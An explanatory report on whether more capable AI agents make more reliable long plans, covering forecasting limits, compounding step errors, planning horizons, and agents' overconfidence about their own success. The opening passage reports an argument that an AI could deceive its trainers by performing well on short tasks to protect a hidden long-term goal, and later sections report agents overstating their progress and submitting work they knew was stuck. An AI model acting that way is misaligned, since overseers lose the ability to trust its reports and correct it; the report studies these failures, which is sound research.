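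In Christiano's other route, an AI might acquire a long-term goal by accident during training. It would then have a reason to perform well on every short task, so that its trainers would leave the goal alone. He guessed that the first route had about a 40% chance of causing a serious problem and the second 25%. Edelman replied that AIs would have to deceive their trainers extremely consistently for this to refute the essay, since otherwise people could still use powerful AIs without long-term goals. Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much better, but said people might struggle to tell which AIs were deceptive.

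The limits of forecasting matter little to this disagreement, because Christiano's argument holds even if Barak and Edelman are right that intelligence doesn't help much with long-range questions.

### How forecasts worsen with distance

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts and well-informed generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, and how likely national borders were to change. Experts were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where expertise had not helped with short-range forecasts.

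In a follow-up, *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, they wrote that they were surprised the nuclear specialists could still tell likely cases from unlikely ones 25 years ahead. This supports Kosoy's point about slow processes, since the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change. It also shows that how far ahead knowledge helps varies a great deal between subjects. But the evidence is thin. Tetlock and colleagues list small samples, a crude measure of expertise and rushed forecasters among the study's weaknesses. Barak and Edelman's argument is also about raw intelligence, which is different from expertise.

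No current AI model has a comparable record, because a proper test of ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes. Over shorter periods, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared AI models with prediction markets, where people bet on events. Both got more accurate as the event approached. Some models beat the market when the event was further away, but the market did better in the last hours because it incorporated breaking news faster. AI's relative advantage grew with the time left before the event, the opposite of what one might expect from Barak and Edelman's argument. But the test partly measured who got the news first, and it provides little evidence about plans that last years.

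By 2026, AI had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions of this kind. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment, because the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024.

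A contest with current human forecasts gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had won by 20 points a year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

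Parity could mean that people and AI are both close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or that AI has reached the human level and will go on to surpass it. *The Copier Line* gives some support for a limit. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. But a market price combines what many people know, so their failure to beat it doesn't prove that nobody could.

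In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a case where more capable models did worse as they predicted further ahead. They showed the start of a series of numbers to as many as 30 models and asked for a range of possible later values. They calculated the correlation between the models' general capability and their accuracy, where 1 means that more capable models were always more accurate and −1 means that they were always less accurate.

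| What the models forecast | Near future | Far future |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | +0.67 | −0.42 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

The more capable models were better at spotting accelerating growth, but they extended it too far. Weekly measles cases that start at 100 and double every two weeks would reach 102,400 after 20 weeks, but real outbreaks peak and decline. The models' high estimates followed the growth upwards, while their low estimates hardly moved. More capable models did better on series that grew in a straight line before crashing, so sudden change alone doesn't explain why they did worse when growth accelerated. They also did better on yes-or-no questions about the strategy game, which don't penalise a wildly high estimate in the same way.

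This goes further than Barak and Edelman, who claimed that the advantage of intelligence shrinks with distance but not that it becomes a handicap. But much of the error seems avoidable. Telling the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases in a named country changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Such context didn't help with hyperinflation, although the models could recognise nearly all of the episodes when asked directly. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it followed the trend anyway and overshot by a factor of about seven million. Merrill and colleagues tested no model newer than Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and they limited most models' reasoning in the tests on real data. In the strategy game, though, the reversal was stronger among models that reasoned at their default setting.

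## Whether better agents choose shorter plans

If two plans reach the same goal and their steps are equally risky, an agent that understands compounding risk should pick the one with fewer steps. Better agents might therefore choose shorter plans, and become more reliable partly for that reason.

But agents, and the people who give them work, also choose how much to attempt. A more reliable agent can take on projects that a weaker one would almost certainly fail. If it takes them on, its plans will get longer, and it may fail as often as the weaker agent did.

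### How long a plan is worth attempting

A simple calculation illustrates this, though it doesn't describe any real agent. Suppose a plan of n steps earns n points if every step succeeds and nothing if any step fails. If each step succeeds independently with chance p, the plan earns on average

n × p^n

Adding a step to a 10-step plan raises the prize by 10%, while adding one to a 200-step plan raises it by only 0.5%. At a step error rate of 1%, either addition cuts the chance of winning the prize by 1%. It therefore pays to lengthen the plan until it has about 100 steps. The general formula for the best length is

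n = −1 / ln(p)

The best length is about 99 steps at p = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at p = 0.999. The chance of success at that length is always 1/2.718, or 37%. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors should attempt plans ten times as long. It will then average 368 points per attempt instead of 37, but it will still fail 63% of the time, so you can't tell from its failure rate that it is a far better agent.

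The 37% depends on what success earns and what failure costs.

| Assumption | Best plan at p = 0.99 | Best plan at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Success earns n points, failure costs nothing | 99 steps, 37% success | 1,000 steps, 37% success |
| Success earns only √n points | 50 steps, 61% success | 500 steps, 61% success |
| Failure costs a fixed 50 points | 49 steps, 61% success | 950 steps, 39% success |
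| Failure costs as much as success would have earned | 31 steps, 73% success | 315 steps, 73% success |

If failure costs a fixed L points, the best length becomes

n = −1 / ln(p) − L

so each point of loss takes one step off the plan. A loss of 50 points halves the weaker agent's best plan but hardly affects the stronger agent's. The stronger agent then fails more often than the weaker one, 61% of the time compared with 39%. If failure costs 100 points, the weaker agent shouldn't attempt anything, while the stronger one should still attempt plans of about 900 steps.

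The calculation also assumes that the agent gets one attempt and that a half-finished plan is worthless. If the work can be split into pieces that are each useful on their own, short plans are better. With time for 1,000 steps at p = 0.99, an agent would earn about 366 points from ten plans of 100 steps and about 904 points from a hundred plans of ten steps.

An agent also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of p to choose well. If it believes its error rate is 0.1% per step when it is actually 1%, it will choose a 1,000-step plan, which will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

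### When the goal is fixed

If the goal is fixed, a longer plan achieves nothing more, and a skilled agent may know a shorter one. Deleting duplicate rows from a spreadsheet by hand takes a step for every row, but someone who knows the right command can do it in one step. Similarly, the models that wrote a short program for the Tower of Hanoi didn't have to write out 32,767 moves themselves.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 27 AI models the same tools and 191 tasks, such as checking an expense claim against a receipt and a company's rules. Among models from the same company, the better performers usually made fewer tool calls and did less unnecessary work. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both reached the right answer, Sol in three steps and DeepSeek in 15. Only two steps in each run produced new evidence.

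A longer plan can still be safer than a shorter one. A plan with five steps that each have a 5% risk of failure succeeds 77% of the time, while one with twenty steps that each have a 1% risk succeeds 82% of the time. Adding a check after every step of a 20-step plan doubles its length but can also make it more reliable. If each step has a 5% error rate and the checks repair 90% of errors without causing new ones, the plan's chance of success rises from 36% to 90%. A better agent could therefore reasonably choose a longer plan for the same goal.

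### Planning with an inaccurate model of the world

Before acting, many planning programs try out sequences of actions in a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. If the world model is perfect, looking further ahead can only improve the plan, though it takes more computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when a program has to estimate its world model from limited data, looking less far ahead can produce better decisions, even if computation is unlimited.

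They used a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, to control how far ahead the program looked. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so the program looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. That is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and two or three at γ = 0.6.

The problem is overfitting, in which a program fits accidents in its data as if they were real patterns. A program with γ = 0 takes whichever action has the largest immediate reward, so if it knows the rewards, errors in its predictions of what happens next don't affect its choice. As γ rises, more strategies could be best depending on those predictions, and a bad one can more easily look best by chance. In a problem with ten situations and two actions in each, there are 1,024 strategies. Only one can be best at γ = 0, but at least 256 can be when γ is close enough to 1.

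Jiang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the loss compared with perfect planning is at most

R(G − γ) / ((1 − G)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(C / 2N)

Here R is the largest reward for one step, G is the discount factor that defines the real goal, and N is how many times the program has observed each action in each situation. C grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies that could be best. The term before the plus sign is the loss from being short-sighted, which shrinks as γ rises towards G. The term after it is the loss from errors in the world model, which grows with γ but shrinks with more data. The best γ is therefore usually between 0 and G, and it rises as the program collects data.

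The researchers tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with G set at 0.99. On average, the best γ was well below 0.99, and in almost every problem it tended to rise with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in a program that had an accurate simulator but could try only a limited number of action sequences. An intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth grew as the number of sequences rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

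Planning theory therefore gives another reason to expect better agents to make longer plans. An agent with poor predictions should look only a little way ahead, but it can look further as its predictions improve.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, used short simulated sequences for a similar reason. They trained a program to control a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper over runs of 1,000 steps. The program learned partly by practising in a world model, starting from states the robot had reached. Lengthening these practice sequences from one step to 15 during training worked best. Sequences of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the model's predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. Because each sequence started from a real state, the program learned a 1,000-step task without having to predict 1,000 steps ahead.

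How far ahead an agent should plan can also vary within a task. The program in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) learned how inaccurate its world model was in each situation, and planned less far ahead where errors built up quickly. This made its learning considerably more efficient.

Better predictions of the next step don't always lead to better long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version that best predicted a single step was the worst of the three for long-range planning. One possible reason is that the planner relied too heavily on this version's predictions and made nearly the largest moves available, which carried it past the goal. But the versions also differed in how much history they used, and three versions are too few to tell which difference mattered.

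### How often to replan

A controller can look far ahead without committing to a long plan. It plans several steps, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Planning the later steps helps the controller choose a good first step, and it can revise them after each new observation instead of relying on old predictions.

Even a controller that constantly replans can perform worse if it plans too far ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) tested one on four simulated control tasks. It normally planned six steps ahead, and planning between six and 14 steps ahead worked best, depending on the task. When it planned 20 steps ahead, its scores on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than when it planned six, and planning took at least three times as long.

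A language model that replans may also change its plan too often. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often Llama 3.3 70B wrote a new plan while playing Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools.

| How often the model planned | Average score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
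| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as much compute as planning every four steps and lost most of the benefit. In a second task, finding a route through a partly hidden network, the model doubled back most often when it planned at every step, but it also doubled back a lot when it never planned. The best planning frequency depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the network task with no plan or a single plan at the start, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need more.

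When the researchers told models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never. The researchers had more success training Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, first on examples of when to plan and then through reinforcement learning on the game. As it improved, it planned less often and wrote shorter plans. It finished with a score of 0.387, slightly above the larger model's best, while writing 85% fewer tokens.

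The trained model wrote less and kept each plan for longer, but this isn't quite evidence that better agents choose plans with fewer steps. A plan as short as "Find iron and make a pickaxe" may take a hundred moves to carry out. A general plan also tends to stay useful for longer than a detailed one, because small changes in the world don't make it obsolete.

### Training that penalises length

Paglieri and colleagues also tried penalising the model 0.001 or 0.005 points for every token it used for planning. Both penalties made the model plan less often and write shorter plans, with little effect on its score. They suggest that after enough practice, the model no longer needed to write down much of its planning. But in earlier experiments, where they penalised frequent planning along with long answers and invalid moves, the model often stopped planning altogether.

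Developers can also penalise the number of actions an agent takes. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of MiMo-V2.6, a language model, penalised overly long runs during reinforcement learning, but only when the runs succeeded. Penalising only successful runs makes sense, because an agent penalised for every step of a failed run could lose fewer points by giving up early.

Even so, a length penalty can discourage useful checks. Suppose an agent earns one point for success and loses 0.001 points for each step, and it's considering 20 checks that would catch 90% of the errors in a 20-step plan. The checks would add 0.02 points to the penalty. If the agent's error rate is 5% per step, they raise its chance of success from 36% to 90%, which gains far more than 0.02 points on average. If its error rate is 0.1%, they raise its chance from 98.0% to 99.8%, which gains only 0.018 points.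 Training would then teach the better agent to skip the checks, even if its users would gladly wait for 99.8%.

### How many steps agents take

Researchers have measured the length of agents' runs much more often than the length of their plans. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 100 tasks that required changes to large, unfamiliar programs. Each model attempted each task five times. The table gives the results for five of the models.

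| Model | Median steps per run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 160 | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 127 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 166 | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 73 | 32.2% |

The difference in score between the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could easily be due to chance, but Opus took almost five times as many steps. Within each model's runs, length was also nearly unrelated to score. Astra was more consistent, getting full marks on all five attempts at 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. Opus got full marks at least once on more tasks (47 compared with 36). Astra's consistency fits the idea that shorter runs are more reliable, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

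A step in this study is one turn by the model, and a turn can contain a lot of work or very little. If every step carried the same independent risk, the share of runs with full marks would imply an error rate of 4.3% per step for Astra and 0.8% for Opus. This gap more likely reflects Astra doing more in each step. Each model also had tools designed by its own developer, which could affect how many turns it needed. *Odysseys* (2026) found a similar difference between two earlier models on web tasks, where GPT-5.4 averaged about two actions per turn and Claude Opus 4.6 always took exactly one.

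There is no clear trend across generations either. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), newer GPT models solved optimisation problems more efficiently, partly by considering more options in each turn. But in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Gemini Flash 3.8 used 796 million tokens and completed 21% of the work, while version 3.7 used 486 million and completed 25%. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that the stronger of the two Claude models took more steps than the weaker one, whereas Liu and colleagues found that the stronger models within a company usually took fewer.

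A run can also be long because the agent ran into trouble, and this is often the reason, rather than a long plan. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 questions that it had to answer with a chemistry simulator. The model was right about half the time when it took between five and 11 steps, but in only one of the 11 runs that took 20 or more. The long runs consisted largely of retries after something had gone wrong. An agent that makes fewer mistakes will need fewer retries, which will shorten these runs even if its plans are as long as before.

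### Whether stronger agents attempt more

If stronger agents attempt more ambitious plans, some of their failures should come from attempting too much. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reported something like this after 23,392 runs by ten openly available models. They looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent results. On tasks that would take a person two hours or more, they detected meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but in at most 4% of any other model's. These two models also had the highest scores on such tasks when partly finished work counted. Khanal and colleagues concluded that strong models have more meltdowns because they pursue ambitious strategies with many steps, while weak models follow simple routines coherently but don't finish the task.

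That is only one possible explanation, because the researchers didn't measure how long or ambitious the models' plans were. Kimi K2.5 fully completed about 80% of the longest tasks, the same share as DeepSeek V3, and its meltdown rate was only 4%.

The method of detecting meltdowns is also questionable. It measures how varied the agent's last five tool calls were, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ)

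where pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i. The software records a meltdown when H rises above 1.711 bits. Five calls to three different tools give at most 1.52 bits, and five calls to four different tools give 1.92. An agent that lists the files in a folder, reads two of them, runs a test and writes a correction could therefore count as melting down while working sensibly. An agent that makes the same failing call five times has an entropy of zero, so the method misses the simplest kind of loop. The 19% may partly reflect how many different tools DeepSeek V3 used.

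Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, which is its rate on tasks of five minutes or less. But a two-hour task contains 24 five-minute pieces. If all 24 had to succeed and each did so independently 92.9% of the time, the whole task would succeed only 17% of the time. Splitting helps only if the agent can check each piece and redo the ones that fail.

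People often decide how much an agent attempts. OpenAI found that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks as the agents improved. If people keep doing this, the overall failure rate could stay the same even as agents fail less often on tasks of any given length.

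## Whether agents know how likely their plans are to fail

To choose a sensible plan length, an agent needs to know roughly how often it goes wrong, but most agents that researchers have tested greatly overestimate how often they will succeed. Their estimates are still somewhat useful, because they tend to be higher for tasks the agents go on to complete. Training can also improve the estimates.

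### What a self-aware plan contains

In this report, a plan is self-aware if it includes an estimate of its own chance of failure, checks at the steps most likely to go wrong, fallbacks for when they do, and a point at which the agent will stop or ask for help. The term does not imply consciousness. For example, an agent grading students' programs might expect trouble finding the email with a student's latest version. It could compare the dates of the attachments before running anything, look for a version number if the dates match, and write to the teacher if that fails too.

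A small error in an agent's estimate of how often each step succeeds can make it far too confident in a long plan. Suppose an agent plans 50 steps and believes that each succeeds 99% of the time, so it expects the plan to work 61% of the time. If each step actually succeeds 97% of the time, the plan works 22% of the time.

Suppose a job is worth $100, and an expert who charges $40 would raise the chance of success to 90%. Hiring the expert is worth $50 on average, so it pays off when the agent's own chance of success is below 50%. An agent that puts its chance at 61% when it is really 22% will work alone and average $22. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind for an agent that keeps updating its estimate as it works, and proves that the rule's success depends on how well calibrated the agent's beliefs are.

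Even with an accurate estimate of how likely the whole plan is to fail, an agent needs to know how risky each step is to decide where to put its checks. In the grading plan with one weak step, improving the other nineteen made almost no difference.

### Calibration and telling tasks apart

To measure calibration, researchers group an agent's predictions by stated confidence and compare each group with how often the agent succeeded. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

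ECE = Σ (share of predictions in group) × |actual success rate − average confidence|

Suppose an agent predicts its chance of success on 100 tasks. It predicts 90% for 60 tasks and completes 45 of them (75%). It predicts 50% for the other 40 and completes 16 (40%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.13.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which tasks it will fail. If it succeeds on 30% of tasks and states 30% for every one, its ECE is zero. Researchers measure how well an agent's estimates separate successes from failures with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An agent that states 90% for every task it will complete and 80% for every task it will fail has an AUROC of 1, although it is badly overconfident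 about the tasks it fails.

Poor calibration is easier to correct than an inability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. If an agent's plans succeed about 35% of the time when it predicts 80%, anyone with a record of its predictions and results can adjust its estimates to match. This adjustment can't separate easy tasks from hard ones if the agent gives them all the same estimate.

This research began with factual questions. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits them with showing that larger models can give useful estimates when asked in the right format. Predicting the outcome of a long task is different because success depends on many actions whose results the model hasn't seen yet.

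### Predicting success before and during a task

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python problems and asked how likely they were to solve each one. They turned reasoning off, since a model that could reason might solve the problem before making its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing problems they would solve from problems they wouldn't (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at making this distinction. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and several made the distinction better than most of the Claude models.

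In the second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in a row, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. It could do half of the tasks, so on average it would earn nothing by accepting every offer and 50 cents per offer by accepting only the tasks it could do. The models could see their earlier results and were told that failing at a contract they had accepted was a sign of overconfidence. By the ninth offer, every model still overestimated its chances of success.

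Some models nevertheless earned more as they went on. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet had become more willing to refuse, which let it use the information already in its estimates, but it was no better at telling tasks apart. If a model accepts only the half of the offers it is most confident about, and 65% of those succeed, it earns 15 cents per offer without any improvement in its estimates.

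Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions made sense given their estimates of their chances of success. Each model fairly consistently accepted work when its estimate was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. The models lost money because their estimates were too high.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs and re-estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but later it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

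### What agents expect of finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at several points during it, and after reading the finished code. In a final variation, the second agent had to look for bugs in the finished code before estimating.

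| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Three-quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Claude's lower estimates late in the work had little to do with how the run was going. Between the first and last estimates made during the work, its confidence fell by an average of 46 percentage points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped this way would have been at least as likely to abandon a good run as a bad one.

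Barkan and colleagues found that confidence rose during the work, while Kaddour and colleagues found that it fell. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer. Agents can be very optimistic in the middle of a project. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes one that said "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was supposed to improve on.

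An agent can also become overconfident after seeing a plausible-looking result. On a task to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success, because it wasn't sure that anyone could find the setting's exact name without outside documentation. After seeing the code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64) than after it (0.51 to 0.58), but 100 tasks are too few to be sure of such small differences.

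Looking for bugs improved the models' estimates, but for different reasons. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad code, so a simple adjustment based on its past record would have worked better. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad code, which suggests that they had found real problems, though the difference could be due to chance. Asking several models for an ordinary estimate beforehand did not protect against error. All three agreed on whether success was likely for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

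*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) shows the same overconfidence in newer models. The study gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 100 simulated household tasks. The tasks ranged from waving a hand to cleaning up a stain and then sitting down. The software sometimes made an action fail without reporting an error, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding.

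Before starting, the models were fairly good at predicting which tasks they would complete, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87. This is better than in the coding study, probably in part because it is easy to see that waving is simpler than a chore with several parts. They were worse at noticing when things went wrong, and late in a run they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one run the agent dropped a piece of bread, saw that its hand was empty and reported with 88% confidence that it had made progress towards eating the bread. Mistaking setbacks for progress also made the models more confident of finishing the whole task, so an agent that does this would get little use from a plan to stop when things go badly.

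### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Choosing among plans makes an agent overconfident even if its estimates are right on average, because the plan that looks best is usually one whose estimate is too high. Suppose an agent considers ten plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and its estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations too high. The agent will therefore expect to succeed about 65% of the time but will succeed 50% of the time.

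James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It gets worse with more options: *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and about two standard deviations for thirty. The curse weakens when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives a disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, for three options spaced one standard deviation apart.

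The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind:

corrected estimate = m + (s² / (s² + e²)) × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average chance of success, s is the standard deviation of the plans' true chances, and e is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. For the ten equally good plans, s is zero and the formula moves every estimate to 50%. If the true chances vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the errors, the best-looking of ten plans has an estimate of about 72% on average. The formula corrects this to 61%, which is the average true chance of plans chosen this way. Choosing the best-looking plan therefore raises the chance of success by about 11 points on average, half the apparent gain of about 22.

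The correction can also change which plan is best. If m is 50% and s is 10 points, the formula lowers the estimate for a familiar plan from 62% (give or take 3 points) to 61%, and the estimate for an untried plan from 70% (give or take 20 points) to 54%. The correction matters most for long plans, because small errors in the estimates for steps can add up to a large error in the estimate for the whole plan.

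A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious what average to start from. An agent's record on similar tasks is a natural choice, just as people can reduce the planning fallacy by starting from how similar projects turned out.

The winner's curse affects AI systems that try to improve themselves. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version if it scored better on a small test. When the test had 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on questions not used to choose that version. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

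Nobody has measured how much of agents' overconfidence comes from the optimizer's curse. The curse probably doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of 99%, since Kaddour and colleagues asked the model to judge a task rather than choose among plans.

### What training rewards

Most tests and much of training reward only success. An agent that attempts a task with a 5% chance of success then scores 0.05 points on average, while one that admits it can't do the task scores zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep making things up partly because this kind of grading rewards guessing. It recommends changing how the most influential existing tests are scored, because adding a few tests of honesty would leave the main incentive in place. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, for instance, guessing would raise the average score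 only when the chance of being right was above 50%. With a three-point penalty, the threshold would be 75%.

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), had a model give an answer together with its confidence q, and used the reward

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is called the Brier score. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². At p = 0.5, an honest model earns 0.25 on average, while one that states 100% earns zero.

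A model might try to cheat by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. That scores exactly zero, which is never more than the p² an honest attempt scores on average. Other scoring rules can lack this property, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a logarithmic penalty would make deliberately wrong answers attractive. With natural logarithms, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would score −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would still score zero.

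*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended the idea to tasks with many steps. At every step, the agent stated how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed, and that number was scored against the final result during training. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was trained this way on household tasks in a text-based simulation, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

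It mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, which helps an agent decide whether to start or ask for help. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder. That skill would help an agent decide whether to abandon a run and try again.

Hathidara also trained models on recorded runs, but the raw scores overstate the benefit. On an online shopping task, training raised AUROC from 0.46 to 0.85, but a predictor that used only how far the run had got and how much the model had written reached 0.80. On the other two kinds of task, that predictor matched or beat the trained model's confidence. After Hathidara controlled for those two factors, the trained model's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.81, so it had learned something beyond them.

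### Whether agents ask for help

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 database and software tasks and, for each one, removed or obscured three to five pieces of information the agent needed. The agent could get each piece by asking a simulated person the right question. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick" pit stops in a motor race without defining "quick". The table shows how many tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

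| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |

Compounding accounts for part of the drop, because an agent had to find every gap to complete a task. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts.

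The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude noticed more often but didn't act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to poor alignment with the request, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, models acted sensibly on bad estimates. But those models were given an explicit choice to accept or decline each offer, while the agents in Trinh and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves when to ask.

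Training helped with this too. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each useful question, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its performance on software tasks, and vice versa.

### Whether self-knowledge improves with capability

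A model can become less overconfident just by succeeding more often, without any gain in self-knowledge. If it states 90% confidence on every task, it is overconfident by 55 percentage points when it succeeds on 35% of tasks, but by only 5 points when it succeeds on 85%. Stronger evidence of self-knowledge would be an improvement in how well the model tells its successes from its failures.

On single questions, some recent models have become better at matching their confidence to their accuracy and at being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most leading models from June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, was off by only 0.1. The July models also showed the largest differences in confidence between right and wrong answers.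 *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models weren't always. However, *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had no systematic relation to model size.

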